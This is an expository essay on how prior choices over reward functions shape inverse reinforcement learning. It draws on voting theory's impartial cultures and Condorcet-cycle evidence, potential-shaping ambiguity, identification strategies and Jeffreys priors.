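The village may be an unlucky example, and the prior may lean the other way in other environments. Lazzati and Metelli prove a version of this for people who choose perfectly. If we don't know where each action leads and put a uniform distribution over all the possibilities, a flat prior over rewards gives every deterministic policy the same probability on average.

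The proof pairs each environment with a second one in which the actions recommended by any two given policies have swapped consequences. Any advantage the first policy has over the second in the original environment becomes an equal advantage for the second policy in the new one. Suppose that Ben, in the village, presses a red button to stay and a blue button to move. He presses blue with probability 2/3. If we swap what the buttons do, he presses red with probability 2/3, so over both versions he presses each button half the time.

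But he goes to the city with probability 2/3 in both versions. The averaging removes the bias between the names of the actions but leaves the bias towards places with more options, which is the one that matters for predicting what Ben will do. And if a learner knows where Ben's actions lead, averaging over hypothetical villages with different roads doesn't justify a poor prediction about this one.

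For noisy choosers, even the averaged result fails. Lazzati and Metelli's counterexample is the problem with one state and two actions. Both actions always lead back to the same state, so there is only one possible environment, and averaging leaves the lengths at 2 and 1.31.

A uniform distribution over environments would also need justification. Gallow spreads probability over all possible desires but assumes particular decisions, because he knows of no natural way to describe the space of all decisions an agent might face. People live in places that they and others have arranged, often to make the things most people want easy to reach, so they don't face a random sample of environments.

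## Flat distributions over preference rankings in voting theory

Elections are a good place to test flat distributions over human preferences, because voters leave records of what they prefer. Voting theorists have used such distributions since at least 1952. They apply them to rankings of candidates rather than to reward functions, so they don't have to choose a reward range or noise level, though they still have to decide what to make flat.

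### Two kinds of impartiality

In the impartial culture, which Guilbaud proposed in 1952, each voter's ranking is independent of the others, and every ranking is equally likely. Three candidates can be ranked in six ways, so each ranking has a probability of 1/6. In the impartial anonymous culture, from the 1970s, every tally of how many voters hold each ranking is equally likely, regardless of which voters hold them.

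Song (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle*, illustrates the second definition with three voters and two candidates. There are eight ways to assign preferences to the voters, but only four tallies:

| Tally | Impartial culture | Impartial anonymous culture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three prefer A | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Two prefer A, one prefers B | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| One prefers A, two prefer B | 3/8 | 1/4 |
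| All three prefer B | 1/8 | 1/4 |

As with the wine and water, each distribution is flat in one description and uneven in the other. They also differ in whether one voter's ballot is evidence about the next voter's. Suppose there are three candidates and the first ballot ranks them A, B, C. Under the impartial anonymous culture, the probability that the second ballot is the same rises from 1/6 to 2/7. Under the impartial culture, it stays at 1/6, even after a thousand identical ballots.

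The gap is much larger in large electorates. With a million voters, A and B are practically certain to finish within one percentage point of each other under the impartial culture, because independent random preferences almost cancel out. Under the impartial anonymous culture, the probability of such a close result is about 2%.

### Majority cycles

Theorists mostly use these distributions to study majority cycles, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This cycle leaves the election without a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats each of the others head to head.

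There are $6^3 = 216$ ways to assign rankings to three voters, and 12 of them produce a cycle, so the impartial culture gives a probability of 5.6%. These assignments produce 56 different tallies, 2 of which are cyclic, so the impartial anonymous culture gives 3.6%. As the number of voters grows, the probabilities approach 8.77% and 6.25%.

To see where 8.77% comes from, consider the three contests A against B, B against C, and C against A. They can turn out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so independent coin flips would give a cycle 25% of the time. But the contests aren't independent, because each voter has a consistent ranking. Give a voter a score of +1 in a contest for preferring the candidate named first, and −1 otherwise. Someone who scores +1 for A over B and +1 for B over C must score −1 for C over A. Under the impartial culture, any two of the scores therefore have a correlation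 of −1/3. In a large electorate the three margins follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, for which

$$P(\text{cycle}) = \frac14 + \frac{1}{2\pi}\left(\arcsin\rho_1 + \arcsin\rho_2 + \arcsin\rho_3\right)$$

Setting each correlation $\rho$ to −1/3 gives an 8.77% chance that a large election with three candidates has no Condorcet winner. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) gives a formula for any number of candidates, which puts the chance at 17.5% for four.

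The 6.25% is the share of possible tallies that contain a cycle. Chance has little to do with the result, because when every tally is equally likely, most large electorates aren't close to a tie. A third flat distribution, the maximal culture, draws the number of voters with each ranking independently and uniformly up to some limit, and gives a probability of a cycle of at least 11/120, or 9.2%. Someone who wants to assume nothing about voters therefore has at least three distributions to choose from, each giving a different probability.

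### Why the impartial culture is an extreme case

In *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) consider three candidates and voters who draw their rankings independently from one fixed distribution, called a culture. The culture can be any distribution over rankings, including rankings with ties, as long as its own majority preferences aren't cyclic. They prove that no culture in this class produces cycles more often than the impartial culture as the number of voters goes to infinity.

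The proof has two steps. First, suppose the culture favours A over B, even slightly. Since its majorities aren't cyclic, it must also favour A over C, C over B, or both. A cycle among the voters would then have to reverse at least one of the culture's majorities, and the probability of that goes to zero as the electorate grows. So cycles can persist only if the culture is exactly tied on all three pairs.

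The second step compares the tied cultures. If nobody ranks two candidates equally, each voter's three scores add up to either +1 or −1, so the square of their sum is always 1. In a tied culture, the three correlations therefore add up to −1. The arcsine gets steeper away from zero, and Tsetlin and colleagues show that a cycle is most likely when the three correlations are equal, which happens only in the impartial culture. If half the population instead ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, the correlations are +1, −1 and −1, and the probability of a cycle is zero. Ties in the rankings lower the probability further, although voters who are indifferent between all three candidates don't affect it.

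This undermines an earlier argument by Jones and colleagues. They replaced the impartial culture with a uniform distribution over rankings that allow ties, and the probability of a cycle with 1,000,001 voters fell from 0.088 to 0.056. They took this as a step towards explaining why cycles are rare in practice. But Tsetlin and colleagues point out that any change within their class would have lowered the probability, whether or not it was realistic.

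For more than three candidates, the result is a conjecture supported by symmetry arguments. It also doesn't hold for every fixed number of voters. Suppose 50.02% of a population ranks the candidates A, B, C, and the rest divide equally between C, A, B and B, C, A. A beats B and B beats C comfortably, but A leads C by only 0.04 percentage points. In a random electorate of 1,001 voters, C beats A almost half the time, which completes a cycle. With 100 million voters, a cycle occurs about 3 times in 100,000.

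### What ballots and surveys show

Ranked ballots give the most direct evidence. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) looked for Condorcet winners in ranked-choice elections from three countries. The American set has 510 public elections and 28 officer elections at the American Psychological Association.

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which 424,413 respondents rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and checked every set of three parties or candidates for the paradox. Song did the same with ratings of politicians in 1,022 German surveys from 1977 to 2019.

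The last column shows the number of cycles expected under the impartial culture if every election had exactly three candidates. Many of the elections had more than three, which would raise the expected number.

| Data | Cases | Cycles or no Condorcet winner | Impartial culture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US elections (Todd and Volić) | 538 | 2 | 47 |
| Scottish council elections (Todd and Volić) | 1,070 | 14 | 94 |
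| Australian elections (Todd and Volić) | 328 | 0 | 29 |
| Sets of three in national surveys (Barbaro and Kurella) | 8,099 | 5 | 711 |
| Sets of three in German surveys (Song) | 181,579 | 206 | 15,900 |

Even these small counts may be too high. Some of the Scottish cases may be ties, and Song's 206 includes partial cycles. In the national surveys, only the 2011 presidential election in Peru lacked a Condorcet winner, and that cycle disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups.

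The margins also don't fit the impartial culture. One of the two American exceptions is a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis with about 10,000 voters and five candidates. The three leaders formed a cycle with margins of 15, 73 and 225 votes, which is roughly what the impartial culture predicts. But the other seven pairs of candidates were between 2,017 and 5,079 votes apart, and the impartial culture makes margins that large practically impossible.

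Barbaro and Kurella explain the rarity of cycles by ideology. If voters judge three parties by their positions from left to right, hardly anyone will rank the middle party last. When nobody does, everyone who prefers the left party to the middle party also prefers it to the right party. So if the left party beats the middle one, it also beats the right one. Likewise, if the right party beats the middle one, it also beats the left one, so a cycle can't occur. Real voters only approximate this. In the 2017 Dutch election, about 80% of respondents had rankings that fit the left-to-right pattern. Fewer than 20% ranked the centrist party D66 below both the conservative VVD and the Greens, compared with the third of voters who would do so under the impartial culture.

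So the impartial culture describes these electorates poorly. Barbaro and Kurella also tested whether each of 1,429 parties or candidates was equally likely to occupy every place in respondents' rankings, and rejected this for 1,422 of them. A single election can't refute the impartial anonymous culture in the same way, because that model treats every tally as equally likely. Across many elections, though, it predicts far too many cycles, with 34 in the American set and 67 in the Scottish one, again using three candidates per election.

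The rarity of cycles is much weaker evidence of which distribution is right. By the theorem, almost any culture without a built-in cycle produces almost no cycles in a large electorate, so distinguishing between these cultures requires other features of the data. Song describes work by Tideman and Plassmann, who compared models using actual elections and American surveys. A spatial model, in which voters prefer the candidates closest to their own position, fitted better than either impartial culture. In simulations with 1,000 voters, it produced cycles 0.53% of the time.

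Many ballots are also incomplete. *Proportionality in Practice* (2025) counts only 13% of Scottish ballots as complete rankings, so an analyst has to decide what the blanks mean. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) suggests that the Minneapolis cycle might have disappeared if voters could have ranked all five candidates. The results also depend on how a winner is defined. Barbaro and Kurella cite a study of 196 parliamentary elections in which most had no party that strictly beat every other, although each had at least one that no other party beat.

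Election data also don't show how people would rank a random set of policies, because candidates choose to stand and parties position themselves to win votes. Film ratings are a partial check, since films aren't selected to compete in an election. In a study of Netflix ratings that Song summarises, about 0.05% of sets of three films produced a cycle.

Small groups may differ from national electorates. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 online polls, and 26% had no Condorcet winner. The polls that had one averaged nine options and only 33 ballots. Ties and chance matter much more with so few voters, so we can't infer from national elections that cycles are rare in committees.

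### Benchmark or description?

Defenders of the impartial culture can present it as a benchmark or a worst case, and they rarely claim that it describes voters. Tsetlin and colleagues write that its lack of realism is widely acknowledged, though textbooks still repeat conclusions drawn from it.

The worst-case defence works for the question the theorem addresses. If someone objects that majority rule will constantly produce cycles among three candidates in a large electorate, 8.8% is a useful upper limit, provided that the population's own preferences aren't cyclic. That condition matters because the maximal culture includes cyclic populations and so exceeds the limit. A cautious designer of voting rules might prefer the approach in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020), which lets an adversary choose each voter's distribution from an allowed set. If no mixture of the allowed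 distributions contains a cycle, even one made partly of ties, the probability of a cycle shrinks exponentially as voters are added. Otherwise the adversary can keep that probability from approaching zero. The designer still has to choose the allowed distributions, but that assumption is at least explicit.

The impartial culture gives researchers a shared benchmark for reproducing each other's calculations and finding out whether a voting rule can fail, but it doesn't show which rule would do better with real voters. Barbaro and Kurella found that the Borda count, which gives candidates points for their place in each ranking, picked the Condorcet winner in 93.4% of cases. The rate was 98% when the Condorcet winner was a social democratic or liberal party, but only 85% when it was a conservative or Christian democratic one. The impartial culture can't reveal a difference like this because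 it treats all candidates as interchangeable.

The defence doesn't apply to predictions, and a worst case for cycles isn't necessarily a cautious assumption about anything else. In an election with two candidates and a million voters, the probability of an exact tie is about 1 in 1,250 under the impartial culture and 1 in a million under the impartial anonymous culture. An official planning for recounts might use the higher figure to be safe. But a citizen who used it to decide whether to make a long journey to vote would overestimate the chance of their vote mattering by a factor of about 800 if the second figure is right.

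## When evidence corrects the prior, and when it cannot

Ballots show that the impartial culture describes voters badly, so anyone who starts from it can correct it. A defender of flat priors over rewards can hope that observed behaviour will correct them in the same way. For many questions it will, and a small amount of behaviour is enough to overwhelm the prior, so it hardly matters how carelessly the designer chose it.

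### Thirty mornings against a million to one

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow here in logarithms. For two candidate reward functions,

$$\ln \frac{P(R_1\mid \text{data})}{P(R_2\mid \text{data})} = \ln\frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)} + \sum_i \ln\frac{P(\text{choice}_i\mid R_1)}{P(\text{choice}_i\mid R_2)}$$

The prior contributes one fixed term to the log odds, while every new choice adds another. For example, a designer might compare the hypothesis that Ana prefers tea with strength 1 with the hypothesis that she prefers coffee equally strongly. Each morning she makes tea adds 1 to the log odds in favour of tea, and each morning she makes coffee subtracts 1. If she really prefers tea, she makes it on 73% of mornings, so the log odds rise by 0.46 a morning on average. A designer who started at a million to one against tea (log odds of −13.8) reaches even odds after about 30 mornings, and about 100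 to 1 in favour ten mornings later.

Evidence can correct the prior only if the prior gives the true reward function some probability and the candidate reward functions predict different choices. If two candidates predict the same choices, observing those choices doesn't change their relative probability. Even when both conditions hold, the learner can infer the wrong reward function if its model of human behaviour is wrong.

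Suppose Ana is indifferent, but on half of all mornings she is barely awake and uses the kettle because it is nearer. She then makes tea on 75% of mornings. If the learner considers only strengths of −1, 0 and +1, +1 fits best, and more data makes the learner more confident of a preference that Ana doesn't have. After 100 mornings, the typical odds against indifference are over 400,000 to 1.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for a method that fits a single set of reward weights, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ with $n$ demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve the error. The guarantee holds even when the model of behaviour is wrong, but the error is then measured from the best-fitting weights, which may not be the person's own. The error also counts only differences in the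 weights that affect behaviour.

Weak preferences take much longer to learn and are easy to get backwards. If Ana's preference for tea has strength 0.01, she makes tea on 50.25% of mornings, against 49.75% if she has the opposite preference. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 60,000 mornings, or 164 years, and a very slight pull from the kettle would reverse the conclusion. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) proves more generally that, for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, an arbitrarily small departure from the model can make a learner mistake a reward function for its exact opposite. The proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which Skalse thinks may be unlikely. Mistakes about such rewards would also do Ana little harm.

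### What unlimited behaviour leaves open

A more serious problem arises when different reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour. Take the noisy chooser from the causal version of maximum-entropy IRL, with a discount factor $\gamma$ and a reward $r(s,a)$ for each action in each state:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a], \qquad V(s) = \ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \ln\pi(a\mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

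Suppose two reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$ lead to the same policy. Then $Q_1 - V_1 = Q_2 - V_2$ for every state and action, so $Q_1 - Q_2 = V_1 - V_2$. The right side doesn't depend on the action, so the difference is some function of the state alone. Call it $\Phi(s)$. Since $r = Q - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, we get

$$r_1(s,a) - r_2(s,a) = \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')\mid s,a]$$

Conversely, adding a term of this form to any reward function raises both $Q$ and $V$ by $\Phi(s)$ in each state and leaves the policy unchanged. This is called potential shaping, and $\Phi$ is the potential. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Skalse proves that the noisy model of Ramachandran and Amir leaves the same ambiguity.

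The potential can take any value in each state. A reward function for 100 states with two actions each consists of 200 numbers. Even a perfect record of behaviour provides only 100 independent constraints on those numbers, leaving 100 degrees of freedom.

To see what happens to the posterior, describe each reward function by the policy $\pi$ it leads to and the potential $\Phi$ that distinguishes it from the others with that policy. The likelihood depends only on $\pi$, so

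$$P(\Phi\mid\pi,\text{data}) = P(\Phi\mid\pi)$$

As data accumulate, the learner becomes certain of $\pi$. Its beliefs about $\Phi$ are then the prior restricted to the feasible set, and more data will not change them.

A perfect optimiser's choices reveal even less about its rewards than a noisy one's. If Ana always makes tea rather than coffee, an unlimited record of her choices shows only that she likes tea at least as much. Under a flat prior on rewards between −1 and 1, the expected difference between the two rewards is 2/3. If the range is −10 to 10, it is 6.7. If she could also make cocoa but still always made tea, the record wouldn't show which of the other two she would choose if the tea ran out. A noisy Ana would sometimes make coffee or cocoa, and how often she made each would show which she prefers.

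### Ana gets a third option

In Ana's kitchen every choice leads back to the same counter, so the free potential adds the same constant to both drinks' rewards. Suppose she makes tea twice as often as coffee, and the learner has watched long enough to know this proportion exactly. With $\alpha\gamma = 1$ as before, $e^d = 2$, so the gap between the two rewards is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

Now she gets a third option, a morning walk. It takes as long as a drink, leads back to the same counter the next day, and has a known reward of 0. Is tea better than the walk?

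The feasible set is the line $R(\text{coffee}) = R(\text{tea}) - 0.69$, and a uniform prior over the two rewards stays uniform along it. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, coffee can't be worth less than −1, so tea can't be worth less than −0.31. The reward of tea is therefore uniform between −0.31 and 1, and the probability that it is positive is $1/1.31$, or 77%.

| Assumed range of rewards | Possible rewards for tea | Probability that tea beats the walk | Predicted share of mornings with a walk |
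| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 to 1 | −0.31 to 1 | 77% | 33% |
| −10 to 10 | −9.31 to 10 | 52% | 46% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.69 to 1 | 100% | 22% |

The designers agree about everything Ana has done so far but disagree about what she will do next. The designer who uses the range from 0 to 1 assumes that no drink can be worse than the walk, so the range is more than a choice of scale. If Ana starts walking every day, the other two designers will soon correct their estimates, but this one can never conclude that she prefers the walk to tea. A household assistant that has to advise her on the first day must do so before any of these corrections.

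### The same kitchen and a different one

None of this matters while Ana's options and their consequences stay the same. Potential shaping adds $\Phi(s_0)$ to the value of every policy that starts in state $s_0$, so it never changes which policy is better, or by how much. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that a researcher can calculate these differences correctly by using $\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ as the reward, even though this is the trivial reward function that fits any behaviour.

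Removing an option is also safe if the noisy model is right. If Ana makes tea on 60% of mornings, coffee on 30% and cocoa on 10%, the model predicts that without cocoa she will make tea two thirds of the time, whatever the potential. This prediction uses Luce's axiom, so it has the same problem with the red and blue buses. Adding an option is different because the record of her choices contains no comparison with it.

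Predictions can also fail when the same action starts to lead somewhere else. The driver in the earlier example turns left at the church to get home, until the council rebuilds the junction so that left leads out of town. Suppose the driver turned left 88% of the time at the old junction, which implies a gap of 2 between the values of left and right, and that every day begins again at the church. The driver may value turning left itself at 2, or may value being at home at $2/\gamma$ and turning left at nothing. These explanations differ only by a potential of $2/\gamma$ at home and 0 elsewhere, so no record of the driver's choices at the old junction can distinguish them. At the new junction, a driver who likes left turns still goes left 88% of the time, while a driver who likes being home goes right 88% of the time.

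Most people would guess that the driver wants to get home, based on what they know about drivers. A learner can use that knowledge only if somebody puts it into the prior.

The same thing happens when rewards depend on how chance events turn out. One driver might value a clear run through the tunnel at 4 and a jam at −4, while another values both at 0. When the tunnel is clear half the time, its expected value is 0 for both drivers, so they make the same choices. If a traffic scheme then keeps the tunnel clear 90% of the time, its expected value rises to 3.2 for the first driver and stays at 0 for the second.

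Skalse proves that any change in the transitions or the discount factor, however small, removes all guarantees. The feasible set then contains reward functions that disagree about the new environment almost as much as any two can. This is a worst case, and small changes rarely reverse strong preferences. Suppose a driver prefers the quiet road to the tunnel by 1 unit of reward, and the tunnel's chance of being clear rises from 50% to 51%. The tunnel becomes the better choice only if a clear run is worth over 100 units more than a jam. A prior that limits rewards to between −10 and 10 rules this out, so it protects against this reversal if the driver's rewards do fall within that range.

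Skalse shows that a better way of choosing among the feasible reward functions can't restore the guarantee. A fixed rule gives the right answer for every true reward function only if all the feasible ones lead to the same answer. A prior that matches what most people want can still give good answers for most people, but its designer has to find out what they want.

Economists often have to make such predictions anyway. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred consumers' preferences under the high tax, then predicted that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on petrol, would benefit most Danes, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. The prediction may well be right, but there is little direct evidence from Denmark of how people would behave under the new taxes, so it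 depends heavily on the study's assumptions about preferences.

### Places the person couldn't go

Under an independent prior, as with Earl Grey and Assam, Ana's taste for one tea is no evidence about another. If the learner has watched her choose among ten teas at home and a hotel offers her an eleventh, the posterior for the new tea is therefore still the prior, after ten mornings or ten thousand. (If the tea had been in her cupboard all along and she had never made it, that would be some evidence that she dislikes it.)

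A small correlation makes a large difference. Give the eleven rewards a joint bell-shaped prior with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.2 between each pair. If the learner has established that the ten familiar teas have an average reward of 1, its best estimate for the eleventh is

$$\frac{10\times 0.2}{1 + 9\times 0.2}\times 1 \approx 0.71$$

Under independence, the estimate would be 0. Relating neighbouring states probably worked well in Ramachandran and Amir's adventure games partly because evidence about one state then also counts as evidence about its neighbours. This helps only if neighbours have similar rewards. If the designer wrongly expects someone who likes peppermint tea to like peppermint toothpaste in the same way, evidence about the tea will lead to errors in the estimate for the toothpaste.

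### Watching the person in two environments

A designer who wants to rely less on the prior can collect a different kind of data. The simplest fix for the driver at the church is to watch what happens after the council rebuilds the junction. More generally, suppose a candidate reward function fits the same person's behaviour in two environments. Its difference from the true reward must then be a shaping term in both:

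$$\Phi_1(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_1[\Phi_1(s')\mid s,a] = \Phi_2(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_2[\Phi_2(s')\mid s,a]$$

Each state has one equation per action but only two unknowns. With at least two actions and sufficiently different environments, the only solutions have $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ equal to the same constant. Rawat and Rust credit Cao, Cohen and Szpruch with proving in 2021 that two such environments determine the reward function up to a constant.

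Later work relaxes the requirements. According to Rawat and Rust, Rolland and colleagues (2022) showed that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee that the inferred reward transfers to a new environment, even when they don't determine the reward completely. Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that watching experts with different planning horizons can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors.

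These results assume that the reward function stays the same while everything else varies. The assumption fails if a driver avoids the new junction out of resentment, or if the patient and impatient experts also have different tastes. The remaining constant can matter too. The learner lacked it in Ana's kitchen when she took up walking, so a second kitchen with only tea and coffee wouldn't have helped.

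### Giving one option a known value

Econometricians usually remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward of one action in every state. Ana, for example, walks on 25% of mornings, makes tea on 50% and makes coffee on 25%. If her walk has a reward of 0, then tea has a reward of $\ln(0.50/0.25)$, or 0.69, and coffee has a reward of 0, whatever the prior.

The method also works when choices have lasting consequences. Let $a_s$ be the action whose reward is known to be 0 in state $s$. Its value is then $Q(s,a_s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a_s]$, and combining this with $\ln\pi = Q - V$ gives

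$$V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a_s] - \ln\pi(a_s\mid s)$$

Every term in the equation except $V$ is known or observable, and the equation has only one solution. After solving for $V$, the researcher can calculate every other reward from $r(s,a) = V(s) + \ln\pi(a\mid s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]$.

Kang calls fixing the value of one action in each state "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because the model can still fit any pattern of choices. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because predictions about a new environment can be wrong if the assumed value is wrong. The driver at the church shows how both can be right. Suppose an analyst sets the value of turning right to 0, and does the same for one action at home and one out of town. The only reward function that fits then makes turning left worth 2. It describes the old junction perfectly. But if the driver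 simply likes being home, the analyst will predict 88% left turns at the new junction when the true figure is 12%, and no test on the old data could have revealed the mistake.

Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the method to cases where the researcher knows the average reward of some reference policy in each state. If that policy picks actions uniformly at random, one common choice is to set the average to zero in every state. This implies that a hospital bed and a beach are equally good places to be, averaged over the things a person can do there.

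A known outside option is sometimes quite plausible. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments. It assumes that a reader who stops gets a reward of 0 and never comes back. This assumption lets the researchers separate enjoyment of the current chapter from the wish to find out what happens next, but it requires whatever readers do instead to be worth the same at every point in the story.

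### Rewards for states only

Machine-learning researchers have more often restricted the form of the reward function. Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, tries to learn a reward and a potential separately. If the reward may depend only on the state, the learner can't attribute the driver's behaviour to a liking for left turns. It must infer that the driver prefers being home to being out of town, which is the opposite of the conclusion that the econometric assumption led to from the same turns.

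According to Rawat and Rust, Fu and colleagues tested whether rewards learned this way carry over to new conditions by disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged ant after training. An earlier adversarial method had learned a reward that depended on how the original body moved, and the ant trained with it failed completely. With the reward from adversarial IRL, the ant developed a new crawling gait.

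This is good evidence that separating the reward from the potential can help, but the guarantee holds only under four conditions that Kang lists: rewards that depend only on the state, deterministic transitions, a sufficiently connected and well-covered set of states, and training that reaches an exact equilibrium. If any condition fails, the shaping ambiguity returns. The first is hard to defend in many human settings. For example, readers who pay for a chapter care about the payment, which is an action rather than a state.

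### Asking for comparisons

A learner can also ask people to compare outcomes directly, though it has to choose the comparisons carefully. Along a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ with certain transitions, the shaping terms mostly cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\Phi(s_t) - \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})\right] = \Phi(s_0) - \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)$$

The shaping terms add the same amount to any two sequences with the same length, start state and end state, so asking the driver to compare two equally long ways home from the church reveals nothing about the potential. The learner can get evidence about the potential by asking whether a day at home is better than a day out of town, because a driver who only likes turning left would be indifferent. The learner must then assume that the driver's answers follow the same reward function as the driver's turns.

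## Priors designed to be neutral

Watching a person in two environments, or asking well-chosen questions, reduces the prior's influence, but a learner can't always do either. A designer who still needs a prior, and accepts that a flat one isn't neutral, might hope that a more sophisticated rule would produce a neutral one. Statisticians have had a rule intended for this since 1946, and Lazzati and Metelli have designed another specifically for reward functions. A designer can also drop the prior and plan for the worst reward function that fits the data.

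### The Jeffreys prior

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same prior however we describe the unknown quantity. It uses the Fisher information, which measures how much a single observation tells us, on average, about an unknown $\theta$:

$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{d}{d\theta}\ln P(\text{choice}\mid\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

The Jeffreys prior has a density proportional to $\sqrt{I(\theta)}$, where $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information. This information is high where a small change in $\theta$ noticeably changes the choice probabilities.

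Suppose another designer describes the same quantity by $\phi$. By the chain rule, the slope inside the brackets is multiplied by $d\theta/d\phi$, so

$$\sqrt{I(\phi)} = \sqrt{I(\theta)}\left|\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}\right|$$

Any density changes by this same factor when we change variables, so two designers who start from different descriptions and apply the rule end up with the same prior.

The rule also gives an answer for the jug of wine and water, once we specify how we will learn about the jug. If we draw one drop at a time, and each drop is wine with a probability equal to the fraction of wine, the jug is at least three quarters wine with probability 2/3. The result is the same whether we apply the rule to the fraction or to the ratio, whereas flat priors gave 1/2 for the fraction and 1/3 for the ratio.

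For Ana, write $g$ for the gap between her rewards for tea and coffee (the $d$ of earlier examples). Under the noisy model, she makes tea with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-g})$. The slope of the log-probability is $1-p$ if she makes tea and $-p$ if she makes coffee, so the information is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p) = \frac{1}{4\cosh^2(g/2)}$$

where $\cosh x = (e^x + e^{-x})/2$. Taking the square root and rescaling it to have a total of 1 gives the prior density

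$$f(g) = \frac{1}{2\pi\cosh(g/2)}$$

The Jeffreys prior improves on flat priors because nobody has to choose a largest possible reward. Its density peaks at indifference and falls as the preference gets stronger in either direction. It gives a 22% probability that Ana makes tea on between a third and two thirds of mornings. Flat priors on her rewards gave 57% or 7%, depending on the range.

### A different prior in the café

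The Fisher information depends on the model of behaviour, so the prior does too. If Ana chooses tea with probability $1/(1+e^{-\alpha g})$, the density becomes $\alpha/[2\pi\cosh(\alpha g/2)]$. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 means assuming she chooses more carefully, and lowers the probability that her preference has a strength above 1 from 69% to 45%. This is because the prior on her share of tea mornings stays the same, and a more careful chooser needs only a weaker preference to produce the same share. If she chooses perfectly, small changes in $g$ don't affect her choices except at $g=0$, so the information is zero everywhere else and the rule gives no prior.

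The prior also depends on which options are available. Suppose Ana goes to a café that serves tea, coffee and two other drinks, and the designer knows that she likes the three drinks other than tea equally. Let $g$ be the gap between tea and each of the others. She chooses tea with probability $e^g/(e^g+3)$, and the same calculation centres the prior on $g = \ln 3$ instead of zero. Before she has ordered anything, the probability that she prefers tea to coffee is 2/3 in the café, compared with 1/2 in her kitchen.

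If the designer plans to watch Ana in both places, the information from all the planned observations adds up, and the prior lies between the priors for each place alone. Cancelling the café visits would then change the designer's beliefs about Ana's taste in drinks, which makes little sense if the prior is supposed to describe Ana.

A neutral prior makes more sense as a way to give the observations as much influence as possible. Reference priors, which the statistician José-Miguel Bernardo introduced, formalise this aim by maximising the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, in the limit of many observations. With one unknown and a well-behaved model, the result is the Jeffreys prior. With several unknowns, statisticians often prefer reference priors because the Jeffreys rule can give poor results.

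Neither rule helps with questions that behaviour can't answer, where the prior has permanent influence. For several unknowns, the Jeffreys prior uses the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. If the unknowns are Ana's separate rewards for tea and coffee, adding the same amount to both doesn't change her choices, so the determinant is zero for every pair of rewards and the rule gives no prior. The reference prior rule doesn't determine how to spread probability over potentials $\Phi$ with the same policy, because observations change beliefs only about the policy and every way of spreading it gives the same expected divergence. Both rules are most useful for questions that data would eventually settle.

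### Equal weight for every plan

Lazzati and Metelli start from behaviour instead. Their aim is a prior that gives every policy the same weight, which the flat prior over a cube of rewards failed to do in Ben's village. They use the fact that any reward function for which a policy is optimal has the form

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a] + A(s,a)$$

Here $V$ is the value and $A$ the advantage, which is zero for the policy's own action and zero or negative for the others. A cap on $r$ allows a wider range of $V$ and $A$ under some policies than under others. The prior therefore caps $V$ and $A$ instead, and is flat over all rewards that satisfy these caps.

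For a given policy, each value can then lie anywhere between $-c_\pi$ and $c_\pi$, and each advantage of an untaken action between $-C_2$ and 0. Converting this box of values and advantages into rewards stretches or shrinks it by a factor that depends on the policy. Lazzati and Metelli set $c_\pi$ to a constant $C_1$ times a correction that cancels the factor exactly. With $S$ states and $k$ actions in each, every deterministic policy gets the volume

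$$2^S\, C_1^S\, C_2^{S(k-1)}$$

The policy doesn't appear in this formula, so each of Ben's four plans has a probability of 1/4.

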